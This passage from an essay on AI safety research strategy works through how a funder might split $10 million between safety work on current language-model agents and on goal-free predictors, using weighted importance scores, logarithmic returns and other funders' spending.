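The same method works for dividing money. Suppose a funder has $10 million to split between safety work on today's language-model agents and work on goal-free predictors such as Bengio's. The table uses tlevin's figures for importance and leverage. The usefulness scores are invented, based on the assumptions that a predictor is unlikely to be ready before 2029 and that methods for today's agents will gradually become outdated.

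| Period | Importance × leverage | Usefulness of work on today's agents | Usefulness of work on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| 2029 to 2036 | 45 | 5 | 6 |
| After 2036 | 13.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 688 | 448 |

The funder should split the money between the two programs rather than give it all to the one with the higher total, because the first dollars in a field usually achieve more than later ones. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a program's funding adds the same benefit. An extra dollar is then worth W/x, where W is the program's weighted total and x is its funding. The best split makes W/x equal for both programs, so funding should be proportional to the totals. Work on today's agents would get $6.1 million and work on predictors $3.9 million. Without the leverage adjustment, the totals would be 415 for agents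 and 685 for predictors, and predictors would get $6.2 million.

AI systems might also do some of this research before anyone needs the results. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that this could make today's research on AI strategy far less valuable, unless that research helps before then. Ord replied that people can rarely be sure which topics AI will take over in time. He calculates that, with logarithmic returns, a topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should still get half as much work as it otherwise would. If only the work on predictors had that 50% chance, its total would fall to 224 and its share of the budget to about $2.5 million.

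These proportions should apply to all funders' combined spending. If other funders already spend $30 million on today's agents and $5 million on predictors, the new $10 million brings the total to $45 million, and the quarter for predictors is about $11 million. The funder should then spend about $6 million on predictors, more than twice what it would spend if it ignored the other funders.
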